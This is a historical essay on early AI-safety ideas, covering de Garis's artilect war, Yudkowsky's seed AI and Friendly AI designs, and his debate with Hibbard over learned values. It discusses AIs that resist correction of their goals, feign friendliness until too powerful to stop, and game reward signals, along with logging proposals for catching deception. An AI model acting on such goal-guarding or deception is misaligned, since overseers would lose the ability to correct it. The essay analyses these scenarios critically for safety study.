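De Garis was as interested in how people would respond to artilects as in the machines themselves. He expected humanity to split into "Cosmists", who would want to build artilects as the next stage of evolution, and "Terrans" (at first "Terras"), who would want to stop them because of the risk to the human species. In 1990 he suggested sending the Cosmists to a distant planet to build their machines, but pointed out that the machines might come back. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, noticed the similarity to Moravec, who also imagined intelligent machines moving away and leaving Earth to people.

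By 2001 Hugo de Garis was predicting a war between the Cosmists, who wanted to build artilects (machines far more intelligent than humans), and the Terrans, who opposed building them. He argued that as robots improved every year, too many jobs and weapons would depend on them for anybody to stop their development. Companies would make their products "warm and fuzzy" to calm the public. He thought the Terrans would eventually realise they had to attack before the artilects became too powerful, and that the Cosmists would foresee this and arm themselves. He expected the war to kill billions of people late in the 21st century.

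De Garis estimated the number of deaths by extending a curve through the Napoleonic Wars (1 million dead), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million). Three wars are weak evidence for a trend, and this trend has nothing to do with AI. He had slightly better evidence for the split in opinion. When he asked audiences at his talks whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk, they usually divided about evenly. But they had chosen to attend a talk about artilects, and their votes don't show that they would go to war over the question. *Hugo de Garis*, a profile on Ben Goertzel's website, praises his engineering but doubts the forecast, arguing that another world war would more likely be about religion, money or national pride.

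"Publicly I'm Terran," de Garis wrote, but privately he was a Cosmist. To explain why, he imagined a powerful alien visiting Earth three billion years ago and altering the bacteria so that they could never evolve into anything larger. The bacteria would have been safer, but there would have been no people and no Beethoven. He thought refusing to build artilects would be a similar tragedy. He also wrote that the idea of history remembering him as the "father of gigadeath" horrified him.

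He decided to keep building while raising the alarm. He argued that stopping in 2001 would be premature, because machines close to human intelligence were decades away and artificial brains would do useful work until then. He thought humanity should have the debate early and be ready to stop later. This position fits badly with his own forecast that industry and the military would make stopping nearly impossible.

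### Kevin Warwick's robots

Warwick was professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading when he published *March of the Machines* in 1997. His group had built small wheeled robots, known as the Seven Dwarfs, which sensed obstacles with ultrasound and learned to avoid them by trial and error, using a simple form of reinforcement learning. If a movement kept a robot clear of obstacles, the robot became more likely to repeat it in a similar situation, and if the robot hit something, it became less likely to. In 1996 a robot in Reading learned to move around this way and sent what it had learned over the internet to a robot in Buffalo, New York, so that the second robot didn't have to learn from scratch.

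Warwick concluded from this that machines will come to dominate humans. He argued that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, and that machines can become more intelligent than humans because their brains don't have to fit inside a skull. He imagined a world run by machines in 2050.

The robots showed that a machine can learn behaviour that nobody programmed step by step, and that it can pass on what it has learned almost at once, as Moravec expected his factory-trained robots to do. But Warwick's group chose the reward and the possible movements, and avoiding walls is far easier than running the world. Warwick also doesn't address what goals the machines would have, whereas De Garis at least described how a friendly machine might become unfriendly.

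Warwick came to think that people should merge with machines, and in 2002 surgeons connected electrodes to a nerve in his arm. De Garis thought merging would solve nothing. He wrote that a piece of future computing material the size of a grain of sugar would so outclass the brain it was added to that the Terrans would see its owner as an "artilect in human disguise".

### Does a bigger brain mean a smarter one?

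Some of de Garis's colleagues accused him of assuming that enough memory and computing power alone would produce intelligence. He said he was open to the objection but that it didn't change much. He relied on the argument from the brain's existence and added that better tools would eventually let scientists learn how brains work.

His numbers suggest that the colleagues had a point. In the 2008 paper he put the brain's processing rate at 10¹⁶ bits a second, using much the same method as Bostrom. He thought a computer the size of an asteroid could manage 10⁵², or 10³⁶ times as much, and he described artilects as trillions of trillions of times above the human level. But De Garis noted in the same paper that the best supercomputers were already close to 10¹⁶ and were nowhere near as intelligent as people, which is good evidence that a ratio of speeds is not a ratio of intelligence.

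The CAM-Brain Machine had the same problem on a smaller scale. The network that Krizhevsky and colleagues used to win the 2012 image-recognition contest had about 650,000 neurons, less than a hundredth of what the CAM-Brain Machine could hold. Their network did far more because they had trained it with backpropagation on more than a million labelled photographs. De Garis couldn't use backpropagation, because his neurons either fired or didn't. Another limitation, according to the profile on Goertzel's site, was that a designer had to specify exactly what output a module should give for each input, and there is no such list of right answers for something like dealing with other people.

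None of this refutes de Garis's safety argument, which never depended on his machines working. He made it when his largest network had 16 neurons. He told the profile's writer that real AI was "still many decades away", and he wrote in his book that if he failed to build a brain, others would succeed. But he also hoped that his reputation as a brain builder would get people to take the warning seriously, so the missed deadlines hurt its credibility. When he tried to persuade the philosopher Peter Singer to write a book on the ethics of artilects, Singer replied that he was unsure where to place de Garis's ideas between "total flake" and "genius ahead of his time".

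## The first Friendly AI designs: a mind programmed by hand, 1998 to 2002

In September 1998 Emmanuel Charpentier, a member of the Extropians list, suggested building an AI by copying the brain's neural network. He wrote that artificial networks were so simple, yet so effective at some tasks, that people could expect memory, analogy and imagination to emerge from them. In *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, a post of 14 September, Yudkowsky (1998) called both connectionism and its old rival, classical AI, "flat wrong". He believed somebody would have to program thought "BY HAND with LOTS OF HARD WORK".

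He used "classical AI" to mean symbolic AI. He defined connectionism as the idea that nobody can program intelligence explicitly, so it "has to be caught in a neural net". Supporters of neural networks don't need a claim this strong, because they could reject it and still expect a trained network to reach human level first.

Charpentier had asked how anybody could program analogy. Yudkowsky pointed to Copycat, a program from Douglas Hofstadter's research group that solves puzzles like "if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" Copycat detects small relations, such as b following a, collects the letters into groups, and tries out descriptions that fit both strings, such as "the last letter". It can build the answer ijl from these pieces. Yudkowsky wanted to build the rest of the mind the same way, by working out the parts of each ability and then programming them.

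Three days earlier, Charpentier had conceded that existing networks only detected patterns, but argued that networks with "many more layers" and other additions could do just about anything. Yudkowsky replied that his desktop computer could simulate a neural network too, so one kind of machine's ability to imitate another was weak evidence about how minds work. He thought small networks worked by association, linking features that occur together, and that the brain used more powerful principles. He said programmers would have to build in memory and abstract thought deliberately, because these "will not appear unless we summon them".

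Charpentier's guess about layers held up well, though his other additions made his prediction quite loose. The two were arguing about whether networks would work, and neither brought up safety.

### A last resort

Yudkowsky was defending *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a design he had put online a week before. He had announced it on 7 September as "about halfway complete" (Yudkowsky, 1998). The AI would have a set of modules, each with a built-in feel for one subject, and a shared model of the world to connect them. Charpentier objected that joining a drawing program to a text-recognition program doesn't produce a mind. Yudkowsky agreed, and estimated that about 80% of the challenge was the core architecture that would bind the modules together, which he hadn't finished. He told Robin Hanson that the "major design gap" was how the AI would form symbols.

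The design allowed for neural networks. In the same message to Hanson, on 10 September, Yudkowsky said he had just added a section called "Pattern-catchers: Neural networks and evolutionary programming". Small evolving processes would run inside the AI, either to supply intuitions or to help it form symbols. They had to be small so that a large population could breed. He didn't propose evolving the whole AI, because he thought people would have enough computing power to build one self-improving AI well before they could run a thousand evolving ones. He also listed neural networks among the field's big insights, alongside Copycat.

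On the same day, Joe Jenkins asked whether Yudkowsky meant to evolve a new mind, and why it would be easier to untangle than a human one. Yudkowsky (1998) answered that it wouldn't be, and that this was why *Coding* recommended neural networks only as a "last resort". He wanted a mind that people could untangle "so that basic improvements can be made". This is an early version of his complaint that nobody can read a trained network, but in 1998 he was worried about slow progress. In 2008 he first stated flatly that networks are opaque, as part of an argument about danger.

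### Why the AI had to understand itself

Yudkowsky called his design a seed AI. His notice for the Foresight Institute's *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published* defined a seed AI as one that can "understand and rewrite its own source code". It would start out much less capable than a person and improve itself.

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, described the process with three quantities. Power is the computing hardware the AI has, efficiency is how much intelligence it gets out of that hardware, and more intelligence lets it rewrite its code to be more efficient. The outcome depends on how much each gain contributes to the next. Suppose each gain in intelligence makes possible another half as large. A first gain of 1 then leads to

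1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2,

and progress dies out, which Yudkowsky called a bottleneck. If each gain makes possible another at least as large, the total keeps growing until something else stops it.

Nobody knew the real ratio, and Yudkowsky subtitled the essay "A Series of Educated Guesses". He gave Hanson an equation for self-improvement, y′ = P(y), in which the rate of progress depends on the level already reached, but said he would bet everything he owned that a real AI would not follow it. He also accepted that the philosopher Max More might be right that AI would stall at about the human level, though he thought it would get past that level within ten years.

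He guessed that the worst bottleneck would be an AI's understanding of its own architecture, which explains much of his attitude to networks. He thought an AI could speed up its existing code fairly easily, but would need this understanding to give itself new abilities. He cited EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that improved its own rules of thumb but could not program itself to deal with new subjects.

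To get past this point, the AI would have a sense for code. In *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) compared this sense to the visual cortex, which turns points of light into edges and edges into shapes. A human programmer reads a tic-tac-toe program line by line and soon loses track of how the lines produce the game. The AI would perceive all the lines at once, along with features such as a missing safety check. One way to build the sense would be to run every line on about a hundred carefully chosen inputs and a thousand random ones, and record what the line did.

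Such a sense would be much less useful in a neural network, where thousands or millions of numbers together produce the behaviour and no line of code is responsible for any one step. An early wording of the seed AI entry on the LessWrong wiki likewise said that neural networks and evolutionary algorithms might have "a much harder time" improving themselves.

But even if a network's weights are unreadable, people write the program that trains it in ordinary code. An AI that was good at programming could improve that program and use it to train a better successor, without understanding either network's weights. It would then have no direct way to check its successor's goals. Opacity is therefore a much better reason to worry about networks improving themselves than to think they can't.

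### Five levels

Yudkowsky (2000) published a rewritten *Coding* in May of that year, and developed it into *General Intelligence and Seed AI* in 2001. The fullest academic version is Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which came out in a book only in 2007. It divides a mind into five levels, each built on the one below:

| Level | What it contains | Where it comes from |
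|---|---|---|
| Code | Source code and data structures, equivalent to neurons in a brain | Programmers write it |
| Sensory modalities | Senses, such as vision, that pick out edges, textures and shapes | Programmers write most of it |
| Concepts | Reusable patterns such as "red" or "light bulb" | The AI learns them from experience |
| Thoughts | One-off combinations of concepts, like a sentence | The AI makes them as it goes |
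| Deliberation | Chains of thoughts that explain, predict, plan and design | The AI makes them as it goes |

Yudkowsky illustrated the levels by asking readers to picture a triangular light bulb. When he first tried it, he saw a pyramid with smooth edges. He reasoned that his mind must have picked out shape, rather than colour or line width, as the relevant part of "triangular". A triangle is flat and a bulb is solid, so his mind replaced the triangle with a pyramid. A glass pyramid has sharp edges that could cut someone, so his mind rounded them off. All this took less than a second. He proposed that a concept sends instructions down through the layers of a sense, from general shape to fine detail, and that each layer either settles any conflict it finds or passes it back up.

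He was right to offer the exercise as an illustration rather than as evidence, since almost none of the process is open to introspection. But he used it to test other people's proposals. In April 2001 Damien Broderick sent the list a link about Hopfield networks. In these networks every unit connects to every other, and activity settles into the closest stored pattern, so half of a remembered picture can bring back the rest. Yudkowsky (2001) thought they were "fine for a monolayer problem" but lacked the structure to visualise a triangular light bulb.

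He was right about Hopfield networks, which have one layer and recall stored patterns instead of combining ideas. The objection doesn't apply to networks with many layers, and image generators built from such networks can now draw a triangular light bulb on request.

*Levels of Organization* is more dismissive of networks as a whole. Researchers had boasted that early networks used the same parallel architecture as the human brain, and Yudkowsky replied that comparing them to an earthworm's brain would have been fairer, but still wrong. He accepted that networks could learn to solve any problem where small changes led towards a solution steadily enough for the available computing power. He called this "generic" intelligence, as distinct from general intelligence. He thought networks might help support a general AI in its early stages, but that they had become popular largely because they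 work without the rest of a mind around them.

This reflected Yudkowsky's broader view that no one simple principle could explain intelligence. He accused AI researchers of "physics envy" for hoping to find such a principle in, for example, logic or parallelism. He compared the mind to a body, which needs a heart, lungs and a liver to do different jobs.

This was a prediction about what would work, and it first did badly on the senses, which Yudkowsky considered among the best candidates for direct programming. The network that Krizhevsky and colleagues entered in the 2012 image-recognition contest learned its own edge detectors from labelled photographs and easily beat systems whose visual features people had designed.

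### Was it symbolic AI?

Yudkowsky attacked symbolic AI at greater length than he attacked neural networks, and singled out semantic networks as "poisonous to AI research". He would have objected to the label "symbolic AI", which people often give these designs because they had explicit goals and programmers were to write them.

A semantic network stores knowledge as labelled items joined by labelled links, so "hamburger" might be linked to "food". Yudkowsky suggested replacing all the labels with random codes. Nobody could work out whether a code such as G0025 had meant "hamburger" or "chair", because the meaning had only been in the programmer's head. He thought the field's most damaging mistake was to copy the surface of thought without the levels beneath it. He imagined engineers who didn't know how a computer adds and so tried to store every sum as a separate fact. They would need about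 18 billion billion entries to cover all pairs of 32-bit numbers, when a few rules for combining binary digits would be enough.

In 2002, Yudkowsky thought the second-worst mistake was writing in knowledge that the AI should learn. A programmer could describe a butterfly, but the description would be less rich than a concept learned from seeing butterflies, which would be linked to particular memories and to related ideas such as fluttering. He called one result of this mistake "opacity", by which he meant that the AI would be unable to modify knowledge that people had written for it. Minsky had used the word to mean nearly the opposite.

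The AI would have learned most of what it knew. But like symbolic AI researchers, he believed that people could work out the mechanisms of thought and write them down. His designs also shared with symbolic AI a system of declared goals, and thoughts built from concepts much as sentences are built from words. The AI could also run old-fashioned algorithms for arithmetic or chess, but only as a person uses a pocket calculator.

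### One goal at the top

*Coding* already had a section headed "No Asimov Laws". In December 1998 Billy Brown wrote to the list that no group of humans could impose lasting artificial constraints on a self-modifying AI, so its goals would have to work on a purely rational basis. Yudkowsky agreed, replying, "Hallelujah, I finally found someone sane!"

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, tried to design such a goal system. It has one "supergoal", Friendliness, which means roughly benefiting people and not harming them. Everything else is a subgoal, and the AI wants a subgoal only to the extent that it expects it to lead to Friendliness. He called this arrangement "cleanly causal". His main example is self-improvement:

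1. The AI wants Friendliness for its own sake.
2. It predicts that a more capable Friendly AI would achieve more Friendliness in future, so it wants to become one.
3. It predicts that improving its own code would make it more capable, so it wants to improve its code.

Yudkowsky warned against making self-improvement a second supergoal with a higher value than Friendliness, a short cut programmers might take if they wanted the AI to work on itself before helping anybody. Suppose the AI then found an upgrade that would make it cleverer but indifferent to people. It would want the upgrade, because self-improvement had the higher value. If Friendliness were the only supergoal, the AI would have no reason to want an upgrade that didn't lead to Friendliness, so it wouldn't need a rule to hold it back.

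A young AI wouldn't know enough to make these predictions, so programmers would tell it some of them. Yudkowsky worked through the claim that curiosity leads to discoveries, with numbers he admitted to having made up. The AI starts out thinking the claim 10% likely. It thinks the programmers have a 90% chance of asserting the claim if it is true, but only a 0.01% chance if it is false. After they assert it, the probability becomes

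(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.0001) = 99.9%.

The programmers can therefore correct the AI's subgoals just by giving it information. Supergoals are harder to correct. If an AI is certain of three supergoals and its programmers try to delete one, it resists, because by its present standards a future in which it pursues only two of them is worse than one in which it pursues all three. Yudkowsky had thus described, seven years before Omohundro, why an AI would protect its goals even when they were wrong. He proposed that the AI should treat its supergoals as uncertain guesses about what Friendliness is, so that it would count a correction from the programmers as useful evidence.

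These goals depend on the AI having the right idea of Friendliness. Yudkowsky knew that typing in the word would not be enough, since that was the mistake he saw in semantic networks. The AI would have to learn the concept from experience, as it would learn the concept of a butterfly, and it might learn a slightly different concept that fit all the examples it had seen. Programmers could read the goal system and see that the AI was pursuing "Friendliness", but still not know what the AI took Friendliness to be. People who train neural networks face much the same problem.

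### Evolution in *Creating Friendly AI*

Yudkowsky spent several pages on whether anyone should use evolution to build an AI, arguing separately about whether it would work well and whether it would be safe.

The first is about how to use computing power. Suppose an AI has 1,000 units of it, and testing a change to its code takes 10. It could spend 990 units thinking of one very good change, or test 10 changes with 90 units of thought for each, or 50 changes with 10 units for each. Or it could test 100 random changes without thinking at all. Evolution always works this last way. Yudkowsky thought this made sense only for "infant AIs" too stupid to gain much from thinking. He gave no odds of success for any of the options, so the example explains his opinion but doesn't prove it.

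He still thought brute force might produce a superintelligence, though he didn't expect it to be Friendly. He thought even a crude tournament between copies of an AI might be enough, given something like 10²⁵ operations per second, about a hundred billion times Moravec's estimate for the brain.

To explain why, he imagined breeding AIs by how well they play chess. The tournament preserves whatever helps an AI win and lets everything else decay. Suppose the first AI wants to reproduce, and wants to win at chess only because winners get to reproduce. In the tournament, an AI that simply wanted to win would always play the same moves, so the more complicated goal gives no advantage, and random changes eventually reduce it to a simple drive to win. A concern for people would disappear in the same way unless the scoring tested for it. Yudkowsky doubted that any test could cover as many situations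 as the real world.

This argument depends very little on the changes being random. Backpropagation also adjusts a system to do well on a measure that somebody chose, and two different goals can lead to the same score throughout training. Yudkowsky didn't extend the argument to neural networks here.

He also described how to make evolution less dangerous. The project would start with an AI that already understood Friendliness, keep its goal system out of the breeding, and have the AI check each mutation twice, first with a tenth of its computing power and then with all of it. If a harmful mutation got past the first check, the project should stop. He thought a project with these and several other precautions "would probably work out okay". But the extra computing power helps only with mutations that are hard to spot. If the AI's idea of Friendliness were slightly wrong, a mutation that exploited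 the error would pass both checks.

He couldn't think of any way to make undirected evolution acceptably safe, and his advice was "Don't use evolution." He worried that others would anyway, because the method was popular with academics and might attract ten times as much funding as its rivals.

### Reading the AI's mind

*Creating Friendly AI* says that its background ideas are not "classical AI", "neural networks" or "agent-based AI". It mentions networks again in a passage about an AI that turns against its makers and pretends to be Friendly until it is too powerful to stop. Yudkowsky proposed a "flight recorder" that would log every input to the AI with exact timing, so that programmers could reconstruct its state at any moment and look for when it decided to hide its intentions. The recorder had to run from the first version, because later versions might inherit "concepts, memories, neural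 networks, or other non-human-readable material".

That list includes neural networks alongside the AI's own concepts and memories. Yudkowsky expected that people could read the code they had written, but not everything the AI had learned with it.

A full flight recorder would be very expensive, so he suggested a cheaper one for projects without huge funding. The AI would help its programmers build a subsystem that wrote readable summaries of the AI's thoughts to a log nobody could alter. This would work only if an intention to deceive showed up in the summaries, a reader could recognise it, and the log recorded it before the AI could hide it.

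## The safety objection to neural networks, 2001 to 2008

*Creating Friendly AI* proposed that programmers write the AI's goal system and that the AI learn what the goal meant. In the same year, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed that a machine learn its values from people's faces and voices. Yudkowsky came to use Hibbard's proposal as his standard example of how a well-meant AI could destroy the world, and much of the safety case against learned systems comes from his arguments with Hibbard.

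### Learning to love people

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, rejected rules like Asimov's Three Laws because laws are ambiguous and somebody has to judge how they apply. He pictured a superintelligent lawyer searching them for loopholes. He thought that brains work by learning, and that learning needs values to determine which behaviour gets reinforced. So instead of restricting what a machine may do, its designers should choose what it wants. He thought its basic emotion should be unconditional love for all humans, and suggested how to build it:

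1. Train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language.
2. Hard-wire what they have learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Human happiness then reinforces whatever those machines do to bring it about, and unhappiness discourages it.
3. Have the machines learn to predict people's future happiness, and use those predictions as values too.

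The first step is supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers. The second is reinforcement learning, with human happiness as the reward. (Training on human comparisons, which safety researchers took up in the 2010s, is a relative of this idea.)

Hibbard expected intelligent machines within about 100 years, and hoped the law would require them to love people, much as it requires cars to be safe. He also saw that his plan could go wrong if a machine maximised average happiness, because it might learn to let unhappy people die. For example, if one person's happiness is 5 and another's is −3, on a scale from −10 to 10, the average is 1. If the unhappy person dies and is no longer counted, the average rises to 5.

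Hibbard later suggested a remedy for this in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004). The machine could go on counting people after their deaths, at the maximum level of unhappiness, which would lower the average in the example to −2.5. He also wanted the machine to give a lot of weight to long-term happiness, so that it wouldn't give people quick pleasures that made them miserable later.

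Hibbard's main change in 2004 was to have machines learn to recognise happiness instead of hard-wiring that ability. He proposed two sets of learning processes. The first would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, and would be rewarded when the humans it currently recognised agreed with it. The second would learn how to act, and would be rewarded for happiness as the first set defined it. He thought this would be safer because the world would keep changing, especially once it contained intelligent machines.

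By then he had heard the objection that both men would discuss in 2006. In May 2003 Yudkowsky wrote to the SL4 list that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would meet a machine's goal of happy-looking people. The machine would seem to work until it could physically replace humans with mannequins.

### The tanks and the smiley faces

In *Two draft papers*, sent to several mailing lists on 4 June 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) asked readers to check two draft chapters for mistakes. He called one of them the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to redirect links from *Creating Friendly AI* to it. That chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", came out in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. In it he quotes Hibbard's 2001 proposal at length as an example of "technical failure", meaning an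 AI that doesn't work the way its makers think it does.

Yudkowsky then told a story about the US Army, which wanted a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks. The researchers had 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set until it classified every photograph correctly, and it then classified the other half correctly too. But when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

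Yudkowsky warned in a footnote that the story may be apocryphal, because he couldn't find a first-hand report of it. He added that people who build neural networks really do have to worry about failures of this kind. The story isn't evidence of how often they happen, but it illustrates how a sensible test can miss one. The researchers checked the network on photographs it had never seen, which would have revealed whether it had simply memorised its training examples, but not a flaw that both halves of the collection shared.

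He applied the same reasoning to Hibbard's first step. A network trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones might also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. A superintelligence with this network as its values might then fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces.

Yudkowsky thought this error would be especially hard to catch because it would show only once the AI was powerful. While the AI is weak, it can only get smiles by pleasing people, so an AI with the wrong idea of a smile behaves like one with the right idea, and the programmers see nothing to correct. By the time it can manufacture smiley faces, it may also be able to stop anybody from correcting it. He didn't think the AI's intelligence would help. Even if it understood what its makers had meant, it would act on their intentions only if somebody had built in a concern for those intentions, which he considered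 a major unsolved problem in itself.

### Hibbard's rejoinder

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of confusing reinforcement learning with one particular algorithm, the feed-forward neural network, in which signals pass from input to output without looping back. Hibbard had meant reinforcement learning as a framework that separates an AI's goals from its methods of achieving them. He later gave as examples evolution, in which survival reinforces some mutations, and science, in which successful predictions reinforce some theories.

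He also thought the smiley-face scenario contradicted itself, because it required an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face. On 7 June he asked Yudkowsky whether he expected reinforcement learning to fail at intelligence or at friendliness. He withdrew the hard-wired recogniser and listed the features of a stronger version of his plan, which he thought a fair critic should attack instead.

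Hibbard was right that he had never proposed using the army's kind of network. His 2001 article mentions neural networks only in passing, as one kind of learning machine that researchers were turning to. But Yudkowsky had already answered on 6 June that the problem applied to supervised learning in general, and that even a network the size of a galaxy would have made the same mistake with the army's photographs.

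In a longer reply on 12 June, Yudkowsky distinguished two abilities that Hibbard had conflated. Discriminating means noticing that two things are different, which any computer can do with two photographs by checking whether the pixels match. Classifying means deciding which things belong together, and the pixels alone don't determine that. Somebody who wanted a network to recognise the weather could give it the army's photographs with exactly the same labels, and be dismayed when it learned to detect tanks.

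His example was an AI that trains on three human smiles, labelled "plus", and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, labelled "minus". It is later given two more human smiles and three smiley faces, along with some galaxies and other things. It could classify only the human smiles as "plus", or the smiley faces as well. Both classifications fit the training examples, and how the AI learns determines which one it uses.

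This answers the charge of contradiction. An AI can know that a smiley face isn't a human being and value it anyway, just as a person can know that saccharin isn't sugar and still enjoy it in coffee. But the example shows only that an AI could go wrong in this way, not that a powerful learning system probably would.

Hibbard's best reply came on 15 June, when he told Yudkowsky that people agree on most classifications, and that this agreement lets them understand one another. He argued that a machine rewarded for agreeing with people's classifications would, if it were intelligent enough, learn to classify as they do. It would therefore learn not to classify a molecular smiley face as a human, since hardly anybody does.

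The 2004 design has a real advantage, because people could object to the first smiley face they were shown. But the machine also has to learn what counts as agreement, and Yudkowsky had already suggested that it might count tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" It might also find ways to make people agree. Hibbard assumed that the machine would try to match what people really think, while Yudkowsky doubted that rewarding signs of agreement would give it that goal.

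The two men disagreed much less about whether neural networks would work. Hibbard wrote that networks without feedback were "certainly" inadequate for intelligence, although he believed that the brain, itself a network of neurons, used some unknown kind of reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky thought that reinforcement learning was inadequate too. In the chapter, he compared early researchers' hopes for backpropagation to alchemy, because the researchers expected it to produce intelligence but couldn't explain why it would.

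Hibbard later took this kind of failure more seriously. His *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) discusses the "delusion box", a thought experiment by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau about a device that lets an agent control what it observes. Ring and Orseau argued that a reinforcement learner would choose to use the box, because it would get the maximum reward at every step with the box and less on average without it. Hibbard wrote that it was important to find a way to avoid this. In 2012 he published a note about his original proposal, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*.

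### Too many ideas fit the examples

Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in his August 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, which explains why examples alone can't settle what an AI will value. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images. A concept here is a way of sorting all these images into "smile" and "not a smile", so the number of possible concepts is 2 to the power of the number of images.

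In a smaller case, an image of four pixels can take 2⁴ = 16 forms, and there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort those forms into two groups. If a teacher labels ten of the forms, six remain, and 2⁶ = 64 of the ways to sort them fit every label. For any unlabelled image, 32 of those 64 put it in one group and 32 put it in the other, so the labelled examples alone give no information about which group it belongs to.

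A learner has to prefer some concepts to others before it sees any examples. This preference is called its inductive bias. For instance, it might prefer concepts that treat similar images alike. Yudkowsky worried that an AI's inductive bias wouldn't match what its makers had in mind.

However, the huge number of possible concepts shows only that an AI needs a suitable bias, not that it will lack one. The counting argument applies to every learner and every task, including the cheque-reading networks of the 1990s, and those networks read new cheques well because their biases suited the job.

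Yudkowsky had a better reason to think values would be harder to learn than handwriting. He argued that some categories are "unnatural", meaning their boundaries depend on what people care about. Someone who wants a machine to make people happy won't count a molecular smiley face as a smile, but the same person might count the Mona Lisa's painted smile when sorting works of art. Pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece couldn't teach an AI whether it is murder to switch off a modern patient's life support, because nobody then had to consider the question. People work out such cases by moral argument when they come up, so the labels they gave earlier can't reflect the answers.

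This makes a mismatch more likely for a superintelligence, which might create many situations that nobody had thought about, but it doesn't show how likely. An AI that had learned a great deal about people might also have learned how they argue about new cases. Experiments could partly answer whether it would use that knowledge to decide what to value, but no system in 2008 was capable enough to test. Researchers have since tried such tests on large models.

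The essay also raises a different problem with Hibbard's original plan. Even if an AI learned exactly which facial expressions people would call smiles, a smile isn't the same thing as happiness. Yudkowsky thought that a powerful AI might wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. A better learning algorithm wouldn't prevent this, because the AI would already have learned perfectly what its makers taught it, and they would have taught it the wrong goal.

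### Keeping a goal through a thousand rewrites

The best-known objection to neural networks in the 2008 chapter takes up only a few sentences near the end, and depends on Yudkowsky's expectation that an advanced AI would repeatedly rewrite itself. The general argument, with some steps that the chapter leaves implicit, goes like this:

1. An AI that can improve its own code may do so many times and become far more intelligent than people.
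2. People can't count on correcting it after that, so it has to want the right things and go on wanting them.
3. Each rewrite therefore has to preserve its goal exactly.
4. Neural networks are opaque. If users can't tell how a network makes its decisions, they can't confirm what goal it has, or that a rewritten version has the same one.
5. Evolutionary programming produces code that usually does what people ask under the conditions they tested, but that may also do something else. It doesn't preserve the goal exactly.
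6. Neither method is therefore suitable for building Friendly AI, however powerful it becomes.

Yudkowsky accepted that these methods might produce AI. His "nightmare scenario" was a set of mature, powerful and publicly available techniques that together produced an unfriendly AI, but that nobody could use to build a Friendly one without redoing three decades of research. He thought faster computers made this more likely, because people with better hardware need to understand less about intelligence to build an AI.

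Some arithmetic shows why he asked for exact preservation in step 3. Suppose each rewrite has a 99.9% chance of preserving the AI's goal. The chance that the goal survives 1,000 rewrites is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so the AI will probably lose it. To have a 99% chance of keeping the goal through all 1,000, the AI could afford a failure rate of only about one in 100,000 per rewrite.

This calculation assumes that each rewrite carries the same risk, regardless of how the earlier ones went, and that nothing ever repairs a lost goal. Neither assumption is obviously right. If an AI got better at checking its work and halved the risk with every rewrite, the total risk would be less than 0.001 + 0.0005 + 0.00025 + … = 0.002, and the goal would very probably survive. It would also very probably survive if the failures had a common cause. For example, if the AI used one checking method throughout, and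 there were a 99.9% chance that the method was completely sound, there would be at least a 99.9% chance that all 1,000 rewrites were fine. But the risk could also grow as the AI became more complicated.

The argument also rests on the assumption that any change to the goal is a failure, but an AI that cared about people very slightly less might still treat them well. The smiley-face example is the best reason to doubt this, because two ideas of a smile can agree on every photograph in a collection and still lead a superintelligence to do completely different things.

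Yudkowsky suggested mathematical proof as a solution. Engineers who design a chip with 155 million transistors can't patch it after they sell it, so they prove that the design is correct. A person chooses the main steps of the proof, a program fills in the details, and a simpler program checks every line. A proof checked this way is as reliable with ten billion steps as with ten. An AI that could prove each rewrite safe might keep the total risk low over many rewrites, because the risk per rewrite would be close to zero.

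But a proof that a chip multiplies correctly depends on an exact definition of multiplication, and nobody had an equally exact definition of benefiting people. Hibbard doubted that lasting friendliness could be proved, and thought that making it "more likely" was about as much as anyone could do. He also pointed out that the most effective reinforcement learners try things like random mutations and crazy ideas, which would be hard to account for in a proof.

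Yudkowsky had no finished alternative to neural networks. In June 2006, Hibbard remarked that Yudkowsky surely hadn't repudiated all of *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he would still call correct, except perhaps a piece of standard mathematics. He stood by some of its criticisms of other methods. He was therefore objecting that neural networks didn't meet a standard that no other method had yet met.

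Even a successful proof would protect only the goal that an AI already had. If that goal was to make smiley faces, the proof could preserve it through 1,000 rewrites but would not correct it.

### Algorithms that people can inspect

A few years later, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky made a case for transparency that doesn't involve superintelligence. They imagine a bank that uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because the algorithm isn't given applicants' race. But the bank's approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and in a test with ten apparently equally qualified applicants, the algorithm accepts the white ones and rejects the black ones.

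If the bank uses a complicated neural network or an evolved program, they wrote, it may be almost impossible to find out why. They thought that two other kinds of learned model were much easier to inspect:

- A decision tree is a series of simple questions, such as whether an applicant earns more than a certain amount, with each answer leading to another question or a decision.
- A Bayesian network (no relation to neural networks) is a diagram of which facts bear on which others, with probabilities attached.

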